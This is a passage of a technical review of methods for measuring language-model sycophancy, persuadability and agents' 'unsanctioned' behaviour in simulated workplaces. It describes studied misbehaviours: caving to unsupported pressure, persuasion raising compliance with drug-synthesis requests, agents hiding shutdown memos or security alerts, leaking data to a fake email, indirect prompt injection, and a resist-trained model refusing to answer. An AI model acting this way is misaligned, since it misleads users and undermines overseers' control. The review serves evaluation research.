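If the limits describe something real about a question, they should help predict which questions a model gets wrong. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. One version used only the 18 capability ratings from Zhou and colleagues, and another also used the question's limits on one or more tendencies.

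The researchers scored the predictors by AUROC, the same quantity as the AUC in signal detection. Here it is the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen question the model got right above a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1.

The first test used 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying passage, and prompts that made models more or less willing to give unfounded opinions. Adding the limits for that tendency raised the predictor's average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019, depending on the prompt. The researchers chose these questions because the tendency should matter for them, and the added limits may have helped mainly by identifying which questions were unanswerable.

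A harder test used six existing benchmarks, including the SAT and the LSAT, none of them designed around a tendency. When the predictor had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, adding three tendencies raised AUROC by 0.0015 ($p = 0.38$). When it was tested on a benchmark left out of its training, the gain was 0.019 ($p = 0.0068$), and AUROC rose for 10 of the 12 models. Each $p$-value is the chance of a difference at least this consistent if the tendencies had no real effect.

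With a gain of 0.019, the predictor correctly orders about two more pairs of questions out of every hundred. Zhou and colleagues, using capability ratings alone and a larger collection of questions, reached about 0.84 on familiar benchmarks and 0.75 on unseen ones. Starting from 0.75, an extra 0.019 would close about 8% of the gap to perfect prediction. The gain supports the claim that tendencies carry some information that capability ratings miss, but it doesn't show that they are a major cause of failure on ordinary benchmarks. They may matter more for agents on long tasks, as the researchers expect.

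The low $p$-value also needs care because the 12 models come from only four families and all faced the same six benchmarks. The result is therefore stronger evidence about similar models than about other benchmarks. Adding shuffled limits would be a useful control to check that the gain comes from the limits' content. Replacing the two limits with their midpoint lowered AUROC on unseen benchmarks by 0.007 to 0.008, and the difference was significant for two of the three ways of rounding the midpoint.

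This test provides little evidence about susceptibility, because the added information describes the questions and the researchers mention no graded prompts for the six benchmarks. To test the measured levels, an evaluator could measure how much a prompt changes several models' answers on one set of questions, then predict which of their answers it will change on another set.

### What depends on the annotator

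All the measured levels depend on the limits set by GPT-4.1, a language model. To find a question's upper limit, the model started at 0 and worked upwards, guessing at each level whether an imaginary agent with that much bias would still choose the unbiased option more than half the time. Researchers also used language models to generate the questions, and GPT-4.1 to identify which option each model had chosen.

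In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, a later collection covering 28 tendencies, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) checked how well one model's limits agree with another's. GPT-5.1 reproduced both of the limits intended by the model that wrote the question in 30.5% of cases, and came within one level on both in 83.2%. One level is a large error on a scale from −3 to +3. Better agreement wouldn't prove the limits correct either, because two language models can share a mistake, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the limits.

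Some annotation errors distort estimates of susceptibility less than estimates of the levels themselves. If GPT-4.1 set every limit one level too high, every estimate of $\theta$ would also be one level too high, but the change from baseline would stay the same. If it spread the limits too widely, the measured changes would generally be too large, but two models that answered the same questions would be affected alike. The comparison between the two Qwen models is therefore more reliable than the claim that either moved by a particular number of levels. Comparisons between tendencies are the least reliable, because each tendency has its own rubric and nothing establishes that one level of risk aversion is as large as one level of preference for red.

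The standard errors don't include this uncertainty because the estimation treats the limits as exact. An evaluator could gauge it by having several people and several unrelated models rate the same questions, then recalculating each tested model's slope with each set of limits.

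## Judging whether a change of answer is justified

A change from baseline shows that an influence changed a model's answer, but not whether the answer should have changed. The history tutor should keep a correct answer if a pupil says it is wrong without giving a reason, but should correct a wrong answer if the pupil quotes a reliable textbook against it. A tutor that never changed an answer would have the lowest possible susceptibility, but it would also never correct a mistake.

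A change of answer is justified when its size matches what the new evidence supports. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that evaluators should judge a change by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is true. A model that changes its answer to match an error in a good reference book may still have weighed the evidence properly, but one that adopts a pupil's wild guess has not, even if the guess is right.

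### Four outcomes and two rates

Evaluators usually have an answer key but no record of how much each message should have counted. Most tests therefore use correctness as a stand-in for justification. They challenge right answers with bad arguments or bare objections, and wrong answers with good evidence, which gives four outcomes:

| First answer | Model keeps it | Model changes it |
|---|---|---|
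| Right | Resists a bad challenge | Gives in to a bad challenge |
| Wrong | Rejects a good correction | Accepts a good correction |

A model can also swap one wrong answer for another, which an evaluator should count separately.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the table with two rates. Unsupported yielding is the share of initially right answers that a model abandons when a user pushes back without evidence. Rational updating is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when given supporting evidence. Four small open models had average yielding rates of 17% to 74% and updating rates of 54% to 64%. When the user presented the same evidence as a personal opinion, updating fell to between 40% and 56%, so these models sometimes gave too little weight to what users said, as well as too much.

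Each rate needs its own denominator: the initially correct answers for yielding, and the initial mistakes for updating. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, abandons 8 of those answers under pressure and corrects 5 of its 20 mistakes when shown evidence. Its yielding rate is 10% and its updating rate is 25%. Dividing both counts by 100 would give 8% and 5%, but those figures also depend on how many questions the model got right at first. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar pair of rates, measured after each turn of persuasion, and reports the model's initial accuracy alongside them.

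A single summary figure loses information. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) takes the share of wrong answers that a rebuttal overturned and subtracts the share of right answers overturned. A difference near zero means the model is about as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one. However, rates of 90% and 80% give the same difference as 15% and 5%, although the first model abandons most of its right answers when challenged and the second keeps most of its wrong ones.

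### Training models to resist, to accept or to do both

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) compares the effects of training for only one of these goals with those of training for both. The researchers had two small models debate trivia questions and generated alternative replies at each turn. Each reply scored points for being correct and for leading to correct answers later in the debate. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. One version learned only from cases where the better reply accepted a correction, another only from cases where it resisted a bad argument, and a third from an equal mix.

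Each version of Llama 3.1 70B was tested in three ways. In the first test, an adversary argued for misinformation. In the second, a user asked "Are you sure?" The third was a balanced test that combined mistaken challenges to right answers with valid corrections of wrong ones.

| Version | Adopts misinformation | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" | Keeps right answers | Accepts corrections | Balanced test overall |
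|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | 73% → 40% | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Accept-only | 86% | 65% → 56% | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Resist-only | 15% | 44% → 43% | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Balanced | 23% | 73% → 73% | 80% | 69% | 75% |

An evaluator who tested only resistance to misinformation would pick the resist-only version, which did worst on the balanced test. Its accuracy also barely fell when it was asked "Are you sure?", but it had started at only 44%, compared with 73% for the original. In some training runs, this version learned to refuse to answer questions at all.

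Balanced training made the two Llama models better at both keeping right answers and accepting corrections. After the same training, Mistral 7B kept 53% of its right answers, up from 25%, but accepted 59% of corrections, down from 66%.

For a balanced version of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities it gave its own answer and the alternative were enough to predict about 96% of its decisions about whether to switch. It had learned to choose whichever answer it found more plausible. This works well for trivia, where plausible answers are often correct, but if a model shared a popular misconception, the same rule could make it reject a good correction. The balanced test also used the same trivia collection as the training, so its results are weaker evidence about other subjects.

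### How far a belief should move

Scoring answers as right or wrong doesn't show whether a model changed its confidence by the right amount. Bayes' rule gives an exact standard when we know how strong the evidence is. After seeing the evidence, the model's odds that a claim is true should equal its earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

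Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.60, which is odds of 1.5. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 should double the odds to 3, which is a probability of 0.75. The model reaches 0.70 when the evidence comes from a neutral source and 0.85 when the user also believes the claim.

| Situation | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Justified by the evidence | 0.75 | 1.10 |
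| Model, neutral source | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Model, user holds the view | 0.85 | 1.73 |

The model has two faults. It updates too little on the evidence, stopping 5 points short, and then moves another 15 points in deference to the user. Someone who saw only the final answer would find an overshoot of 10 points, which understates the deference and hides the under-updating. If the user's view had raised the probability only to 0.75, the two faults would have cancelled out and the answer would have looked correct.

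This assumes that the user's opinion provides no evidence. If the user were an expert whose opinion deserved a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, then 0.85 would be right. Any measure of deference has to account for how much evidence the user's opinion provides.

### BASIL: comparing the user with someone else

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, address this problem by adding a third condition. They ask a model how probable an outcome is given some evidence, first with no opinion in the prompt, then with a named third person's opinion, and then with the same opinion from the user. The change in log-odds from the first condition to the second measures the response to anyone's opinion. The change from the second to the third measures the extra weight given to the user. If our invented model reached 0.78 when a third person held the view, 8 of its 15 points would be a response to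 opinion in general and 7 would be specific to the user.

This comparison separates models that would otherwise look alike. The opinion raised GPT-4o mini's log-odds by 0.40, of which only 0.08 was specific to the user. It raised Llama 3.2 1B's log-odds by 1.16, enough to take a probability from 50% to 76%, and nearly all of that increase was specific to the user.

BASIL also measures how far each answer is from the justified one. It calculates the justified probability from the model's own estimates of the outcome $X$ and the evidence $E$:

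$$P^*(X\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid X)P(X)}{P(E\mid X)P(X)+P(E\mid \neg X)\,(1-P(X))}.$$

With $P(X)=0.60$, $P(E\mid X)=0.8$ and $P(E\mid\neg X)=0.4$, this gives $0.48/(0.48+0.16)=0.75$, as before. Because the standard comes from the model's own estimates, it needs no answer key, so Atwell and colleagues could apply it to moral judgements, cultural norms and predictions of how conversations would end.

A user's opinion raised GPT-4o mini's error by about 0.10 where the model had already over-updated and lowered it by about 0.10 where it had under-updated. The increase is simple arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is already too high must increase its error. But the average error hardly changed because the two effects offset each other, so evaluators should report the two groups separately.

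The method tests whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other, so a model with absurd but consistent estimates would score well. The justified probability takes no account of anyone's opinion, so the error measure counts even a sensible response to an expert as a mistake. The results also depend on how the evaluator asks for the estimates. With no opinion in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5's error was 0.27 when Atwell and colleagues asked for a probability and 0.50 when they asked how many times out of ten it would call an outcome true.

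The third-person condition also helps evaluators check whether a remedy works. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent estimates, the effect specific to the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. Much of the deference had therefore moved from users to other people.

### The Pander Score: reading belief from ordinary replies

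People rarely ask a chatbot for a probability, so *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) estimates one from ordinary language. Language models wrote 32 prompts, ranging from sceptical to convinced, about each of 349 factual claims. Two other models then judged how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim, by estimating what the writer would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true.

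For each claim, the researchers fitted a straight line to the log-odds of these estimates:

$$\operatorname{logit}(c)=\alpha+\beta\,\operatorname{logit}(v).$$

Here $v$ is the belief expressed in the prompt and $c$ is the belief expressed in the reply. The Pander Score is the average slope $\beta$ multiplied by 100. With a score of 28, when the belief expressed in the prompt rises from 50% to 90%, the belief expressed in the reply rises from 50% to about 65%.

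In August 2026, conversational scores for leading models ranged from about 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese developer Z.ai. Every model scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a sign with an exaggerated health statistic. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19 and GLM-5.2 to 70. Accepting a premise is often harmless, as when someone wants talking points for a debate, so the researchers kept only tasks where an accurate view of the claim clearly mattered.

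BASIL supplies evidence and compares two sources of opinion, whereas the Pander Score is designed to exclude evidence. Botas and colleagues chose claims on which users were unlikely to know anything new, and discarded any prompt in which a judge found new evidence. If the screening works, the justified slope is close to zero. The researchers acknowledge, however, that the score can't detect under-updating, so a model that ignored all evidence could get a perfect 0.

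The rankings are more reliable than the scores. When GPT-5.4 mini was the only judge, the models scored 6 to 34 points higher on tasks than when Gemini 3 Flash was, but their order stayed the same apart from statistical ties. In conversation, every model also scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4 mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash.

### How firmly the model held its answer

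Two models can give a claim the same weight and still change their answers at different rates, because one was surer to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two. The gap is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one, on a logarithmic scale, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

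$$\text{gap}_0=\log\frac{p_0(\text{own})}{p_0(\text{suggested})},\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap}_0-\text{gap}_{\text{after}}.$$

The model adopts the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose one model assigns 80% probability to its own answer and 10% to the suggested one, then 50% and 40% after the suggestion. The gap, measured as the natural log of the ratio between the two probabilities, falls from 2.08 to 0.22. The model keeps its answer despite a push of 1.86. Another model starts at 45% and 35% and switches after a push of only 0.35, ending at 38% and 42%. Counting changed answers would make the second model look more susceptible, although the suggestion moved the first about five times as far.

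Yao and colleagues applied this to 13 versions of small open models, saved at different stages of training. Even the versions that had only been pre-trained gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. Giving up a stated answer because a user objected was largely absent after pre-training alone but present in every post-trained version. Researchers were often measuring different behaviours, which helps explain why they have disagreed about whether sycophancy comes from pre-training or post-training.

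If a model changes its answers only when the evidence justifies it, the same objection should overturn fewer firmly held answers than loosely held ones, because a larger lead takes more evidence to reverse. But when the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up both kinds about equally often. Yao and colleagues conclude that these models were complying with the user rather than weighing evidence.

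### Persuading and being persuaded

Arguing well and resisting arguments are separate properties. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024) paired eight models as persuader and listener on 100 ambiguous moral dilemmas. The models differed much more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, the two most susceptible, reversed their decisions in almost half the dilemmas.

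A strong persuader changed the probabilities of Claude 3 Haiku's choices by an average of 0.49 in ambiguous dilemmas but only 0.06 in clear ones. This measure ignores the direction of each change, so random variation inflates it somewhat. Because the ambiguous dilemmas have no agreed answers, the reversals aren't evidence that either model reasoned badly.

Later studies also found that being persuasive doesn't protect a model from being persuaded. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), the best persuaders, including Mistral Nemo and Phi-3 mini, were among the easiest to persuade, while the highly resistant DeepSeek-R1 was only moderately persuasive. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models as both persuader and target, and found GPT-4o far more resistant than the other three. Evaluators therefore have to test persuasiveness and resistance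 separately.

A model's size does not reliably predict its resistance to persuasion either. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested six models with up to four rounds of persuasion towards wrong answers. Its robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of all questions on which a model went from right to wrong. Averaged over general knowledge, medicine and social bias, scores ranged from 3.5 for Llama 3.2 3B to 71.7 for GPT-4o mini. But Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.3, while Qwen 2.5 72B scored only 32.5. Every model scored lowest on medical questions except Llama 3.3 70B, which scored lowest on social bias.

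Two attempts to make the models more robust had mixed results. Asking for a confidence rating with each answer lowered average robustness in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. Fine-tuning on examples of successful persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's score from 60.1 to 98.6 on a new set of questions but left Llama 3.3 70B almost unchanged, at 13.7. The researchers measured only resistance to misinformation, so we don't know whether the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini would still accept a good correction. The results for the resist-only version of Llama 3.1 70B are a reason to test this.

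Persuasion can also make a model more willing to fulfil a harmful request. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), from the Wharton School and elsewhere, tested seven well-known principles of human persuasion, such as appeals to authority and shared identity. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help with making regulated drugs, and compared each persuasive prompt with a neutral one of similar length and tone. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% (odds ratio 1.9). Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19.

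A requester's identity or friendliness does little to make such a request safer, so the increase is hard to defend as a justified update. Its size is less certain than the number of conversations suggests, because Meincke and colleagues wrote one pair of prompts for each principle and warn that the effect depended heavily on how they worded it. They also chose drugs for which the models had sometimes refused and sometimes complied in a pilot. Borderline cases leave the most room for change, so the effect would probably be smaller for requests that models nearly always refuse.

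### When both sides argue

In court, a decision-maker ought to be open to persuasion by either side without simply favouring the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested 20 model set-ups as judges in 15 real appeal cases on which the original judges had disagreed. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote the arguments, and each appeared on both sides of the cases. If the arguments made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time. For two advocates who win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of $n$ trials against each other, persuadability is

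$$p_2=\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n}.$$

If one advocate wins 75% of the time, $p_2$ is 0.25, and its maximum is 0.5. The judges' average $p_2$ across all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. In the most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the judge.

A low score may mean that the judge has a firm view of the case or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score, but swapping the order of the parties reversed 58% of its decisions. When it was given an argument only from the side it had initially ruled against, it changed its decision about 80% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed only 11% of its decisions when the order changed, and one-sided arguments changed its decision in 7–11% of cases. These checks suggest that its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, which also scored low in the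 main test, did so because it had firm views of the cases.

The one-sided test also showed an effect of conversational format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of trials when the opposing argument appeared in the prompt without the model's earlier decision. When the prompt included that decision and presented the argument as the user's reply, the model changed its decision in 55% of trials. The argument was the same in both cases, so its quality can't explain the difference. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, and the result fits Yao and colleagues' distinction between deferring to a claim in the prompt and giving in to an objection. The GPT models mostly showed the opposite effect, changing their decisions less often when they could see them in the prompt.

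It is only partly clear whether the judges responded to law or to style. An advocate given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat an identical advocate without one in all eight comparisons, but the advantage was small.

### Can developers reduce sycophancy without losing useful updating?

In October 2026, Shapira and colleagues argued that factual sycophancy is better understood as a failure of in-context updating than as a bid for the user's approval, the usual explanation. In-context updating is the general process by which models revise answers in light of what they read. The researchers took questions that four frontier models could answer correctly and added claims supporting wrong answers. The models followed a claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and increasingly often as the source's stated accuracy rose. Telling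 a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if the model was trying to please the user.

Models that resisted users' suggestions also resisted those from more trustworthy sources. Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it also distinguished less between the user and the trustworthy source, with a gap of 6 points compared with Sonnet's 20. In the frontier models, prompts designed to reduce sycophancy lowered both rates together, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87.

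Suppose that, after a remedy, a model gives in to 10% of bad challenges instead of 40%, but accepts only 45% of good corrections instead of 80%. Its sensitivity, the $d'$ of signal detection, rises only from 1.10 to 1.16. The model has become more reluctant to change its answers but barely better at judging when it should. If it had still accepted 80% of good corrections, $d'$ would have risen to 2.12.

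Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism inside two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They estimated how much each weight contributed to sycophantic replies, protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary tasks, and set 1,000 of the remaining billions to zero. Sycophancy fell, even with new questions and new kinds of pressure, while general performance stayed about the same. But the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, although the researchers had not used examples of such corrections to choose the weights.

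They also ran the selection in reverse, using only examples of models following reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 selected weights were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with new examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70–85%, which is what one would expect if the two behaviours used identical weights. A third is a little under half of that, so the mechanisms are partly shared and partly distinct.

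When unsupported yielding and rational updating share mechanisms, training that changes one is likely, but not certain, to affect the other. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to hold firm under pressure. On fact-checking questions, unsupported yielding fell by 33 points, but rational updating also fell, by 49 to 54 points. On questions about lesser-known people and works, the same kind of training cut yielding by 42 points and raised updating by about 10. Training models both to resist unsupported pressure and to update rationally improved both behaviours in 9 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. It worked least well for Qwen3 8B, which already rarely gave in. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on 800 medical questions, where models optimised for firmness could become harder to correct.

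Ma and colleagues also tried to separate the two behaviours directly. They found the pattern of internal activity associated with each, removed what the patterns shared, and steered the models with what remained. The gains were modest and varied by model. Together with Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' balanced training, these results suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy selectively if they also train for good updating, but that no current method does so reliably.

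Yao and colleagues' results suggest that a change to post-training might make models give in to objections less often without harming their ability to weigh sources, if they learn to weigh sources in pre-training and to give in during post-training. Researchers could test this by varying only the post-training of one model, then measuring how often each version gives in to unsupported objections and how often it accepts well-supported corrections. Shapira and colleagues' pruning experiment can't settle the question, because they chose which weights to prune using both claims in the prompt and objections after an answer.

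## Testing responses to surroundings and tool content

Material that an agent finds while working can influence it, as can the pupils, advocates and angry customers who address it directly. The material might be a memo about its replacement, a note that someone will check its emails, or a web page written by a stranger. Evaluators can measure the effects by building a simulated workplace and changing what is in it.

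### Varying several features independently

Suppose an agent sorts a manager's messages, and one message recommends switching the agent off. An evaluator wants to know what affects whether the agent hides that message. One possible influence is a memo showing that the company's aims conflict with the goal it gave the agent. Another is an instruction to consult people when in doubt. In this invented example, the memo doubles the odds that the agent hides the message, and the instruction halves them.

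| Rate of hiding the message | No instruction to consult | Instruction to consult |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 10% | 5% |
| Conflict | 18% | 10% |

An evaluator who added both features at once would see 10% before and 10% after, and might conclude that neither matters. Testing all four combinations, which statisticians call a factorial design, lets the evaluator compare runs that differ in only one feature. It also takes fewer runs than testing each feature separately, because every run provides evidence about both. When there are too many combinations to test, the evaluator can set each feature at random, independently of the others, and estimate the separate effects afterwards.

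### Why a change reveals more than a rate

A single rate has many possible explanations. If an agent interferes with a shutdown procedure, it may have a tendency to preserve itself, or it may interfere with any procedure it finds. The evaluator may also have stumbled on a situation that would push the agent into almost any behaviour. To tell these apart, the evaluator can change what is at stake. Take two invented agents:

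| Agent | Interferes when the procedure would shut it down | Interferes when the procedure would shut down another program |
|---|---|---|
| E | 20% | 20% |
| F | 10% | 1% |

Agent E interferes more often than Agent F, but its rate is the same whether or not its own survival is at stake. Agent F interferes ten times as often when its own survival is at stake. Agent F would be more worrying if the threat didn't resemble a shutdown procedure, such as a plan to retrain the agent.

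Even a clear change in behaviour does not establish the mechanism behind it. UK AISI's summary of its research on agents, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, discusses an agent that deletes more messages when its goal conflicts with people's. The agent may be acting against people to pursue its goal, or the conflict may simply draw its attention to the opportunity to delete messages.

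### Twelve factors in eleven environments

That summary is based on the *Propensity Inference* study, in which Järviniemi and colleagues used a large-scale factorial design. They studied "unsanctioned" behaviour, meaning actions a model takes on its own that violate norms or people's intentions. Their 11 simulated environments came from six basic scenarios. In one, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive can suppress a message recommending that the assistant be discontinued. In another, a spam filter can dismiss a genuine security alert about an AI system. A language model judged each run against a written description of the behaviour, and the researchers refined the description until misjudgements were rare.

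The researchers varied 12 factors. They called six strategic because they should matter to an agent that pursues goals and protects its ability to do so. The other six were non-strategic.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the system prompt gives the AI a goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned actions |
| Whether that goal conflicts with people's aims | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
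| Whether the AI faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether its written reasoning is private | Name of the tag around its reasoning |

Some factors had only two values, but others had up to eight, so an environment with all 12 has more than seven million combinations. The researchers drew combinations at random and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. They then fitted a logistic regression:

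$$P(\text{unsanctioned}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-b-c_1(F_1)-\dots-c_{12}(F_{12})\big)}.$$

Here $F_i$ is the value of factor $i$, and $c_i(F_i)$ is how much that value adds to the log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour. The intercept $b$ sets the starting level. When the researchers pooled models and environments, they kept a separate $b$ for each pairing so that a model's high rate of misbehaviour alone couldn't distort the estimated effects. In this report's terms, $b$ represents baseline propensity and the $c_i$ represent susceptibility. The equation assumes that each factor has the same effect on the log-odds regardless of the other factors' values. The researchers briefly checked for combinations that broke this assumption and found nothing significant, but such effects are hard to detect.

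### How searching for bad behaviour makes an analysis circular

The first versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour. A model that never misbehaves provides no evidence about what makes it misbehave more, so the researchers changed the environments until some misbehaviour appeared. This risks making the later analysis circular.

Suppose an agent hides a message in 5% of runs, whether or not it faces replacement. An evaluator writes 20 versions of the scenario, all with the threat of replacement, runs each 40 times and keeps the one with the most hidden messages. There is a 63% chance that at least one version produces five or more, a rate of at least 12.5%. The evaluator then removes the threat, runs the chosen version again and gets about 5%. Because the evaluator chose the version that happened to score highest, the threat seems to have more than doubled the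 rate when it had no effect.

Rerunning the chosen version *with* the threat would expose this error. The rerun wouldn't help if the evaluator had adjusted the scenario until it worked together with the threat. Removing the threat would then cause a real fall, but perhaps only in that scenario, and the evaluator might mistake the fall for evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

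Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested each change on randomly drawn combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. They weighted the draws so that three quarters included a goal conflict, where they expected more unsanctioned behaviour. This made them more likely to keep changes that worked best alongside a conflict, which could exaggerate the effect of conflict. They don't consider this a major problem, but they acknowledge that their environments are unusual, because they built them to produce unsanctioned behaviour, and that results may differ in ordinary use.

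For the same reason, the overall 21% rate of unsanctioned behaviour is not an estimate of how often models misbehave. The researchers also collected more runs where they expected to learn more. Claude Opus 4.5 took unsanctioned actions in only two of the 11 environments.

### Which features mattered

Four factors had the largest effects: giving the AI a goal, making that goal conflict with people's, telling it to avoid misaligned actions, and telling it either to act independently or to consult people. UK AISI estimates an odds ratio of roughly 1.5 for each of the first two. That would raise a rate of 5% to about 7%, or a rate of 50% to 60%. Where these two factors had a clear effect on a particular model in a particular environment, they increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. This consistency suggests a general tendency rather than one specific to a single scenario.

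Threats to the AI and claims about the privacy of its reasoning had less consistent effects. It mattered little whether there was human review or whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything. An agent that cared mainly about results should care whether its action would work, so this is some evidence that the models responded more to the prominent parts of the story than to the consequences of their actions. But the scenarios gave some factors more text than others. Several paragraphs of messages might discuss a goal conflict, whereas the only sign that an action would be pointless might be a meeting in the user's calendar, which some models may have missed.

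Adding irrelevant material to an agent's surroundings had no consistent effect across developers. It increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, decreased it in Meta's, made almost no difference to Google's and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. Some models also suspected they were in a test, which may have affected their behaviour.

### The share that strategic factors explain

The researchers also asked how much of the explained variation in behaviour comes from strategic factors. They compared regressions by log-likelihood, a score for how well a model predicts the observed outcomes. Let $G_s$ be the improvement from adding only the strategic factors, $G_n$ the improvement from adding only the others, and $G_b$ the improvement from adding both. Then

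$$\text{strategic share} = \frac{G_s + (G_b - G_n)}{2G_b}.$$

The numerator adds the strategic factors' contribution when they are entered first to their contribution when they are entered second. Averaging the two avoids giving either group all the credit for predictions that could be made from either group. If $G_s = 60$, $G_n = 50$ and $G_b = 100$, the strategic factors contribute 60 when entered first and $100 - 50 = 50$ when entered second, so their share is $110/200 = 55\%$.

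The real results were similar. Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the explained variation on average, and for 30–70% in most of the 17 models with enough data.

This share depends on which factors the researchers chose. If leaving out the instruction about independence had lowered $G_n$ to 20 and $G_b$ to 70, the strategic share would have risen to $110/140 = 79\%$ with the same models. The non-strategic group also includes the date and the name of a tag. The tag had very little effect, so replacing it with another instruction would probably have lowered the strategic share. Järviniemi and colleagues accept that their division into strategic and non-strategic factors is a judgement call, and UK AISI calls the exact split somewhat arbitrary. The effects of individual factors are more informative than the strategic share.

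A share of half does not mean that strategic factors explain half of a model's behaviour. In a few pairings of model and environment, the researchers estimated how much of the variation in behaviour any formula could predict from the set-up. A fuller regression, which included details specific to each environment, captured about half of that predictable variation on average. The 12 main factors alone often captured much less.

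### Do more capable models respond differently?

Järviniemi and colleagues sorted the models into four groups by capability, mainly using estimates by the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task each model can complete. The combined influence of strategic factors showed no clear trend across the groups. The most consistent change was that more capable models responded more strongly to goal conflict.

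Much of this trend came from one environment, in which a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a computer chip purchase. Failing to send it counts as unsanctioned behavior. When there was a goal conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send the email in 53% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 59%, but both almost always sent it otherwise. In the transcripts, the models often asked the user for clarification first, which may be a sensible response to a tense situation rather than resistance.

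When the researchers excluded this environment and three others where the behaviour could have innocent explanations, the effects of goals and goal conflict shrank greatly in the two more capable groups. The effect of capability is also hard to separate from that of developer, because three of the five models in the least capable group came from Meta and none in the most capable group did. The evidence for a trend is therefore weak.

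Another of the excluded environments shows how inability can look like misconduct. An agent reviews records of tests on copies of itself and should recommend halting their release if it finds cheating. Llama 3.3 70B recommended releasing them in 7,107 of 7,118 runs. But many models often failed to read all the records, so an agent that recommended release may have missed the evidence rather than covered it up.

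### Instructions in what an agent reads

In the last of the excluded environments, the agent receives a fake US Department of Justice email requesting information about its company's spying on a competitor. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the information in 77% of runs, while GPT-5 did so in none of 756. This is a different kind of influence because the email is part of the agent's surroundings but also contains a request that did not come from the agent's user.

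*AutoPI* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, divides what a model reads into the system prompt, the user's message, and data such as documents, web pages and tool output. The model should follow instructions in the first two and treat the data only as information. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in the data to make the model act on them.

An agent needs to use tool content to be useful. If a timetable page lists a new departure time, the agent should update its answer, but if the page contains an instruction to buy a ticket, the agent shouldn't follow it. An evaluator therefore has to measure the agent's response to planted instructions separately from its response to ordinary information.

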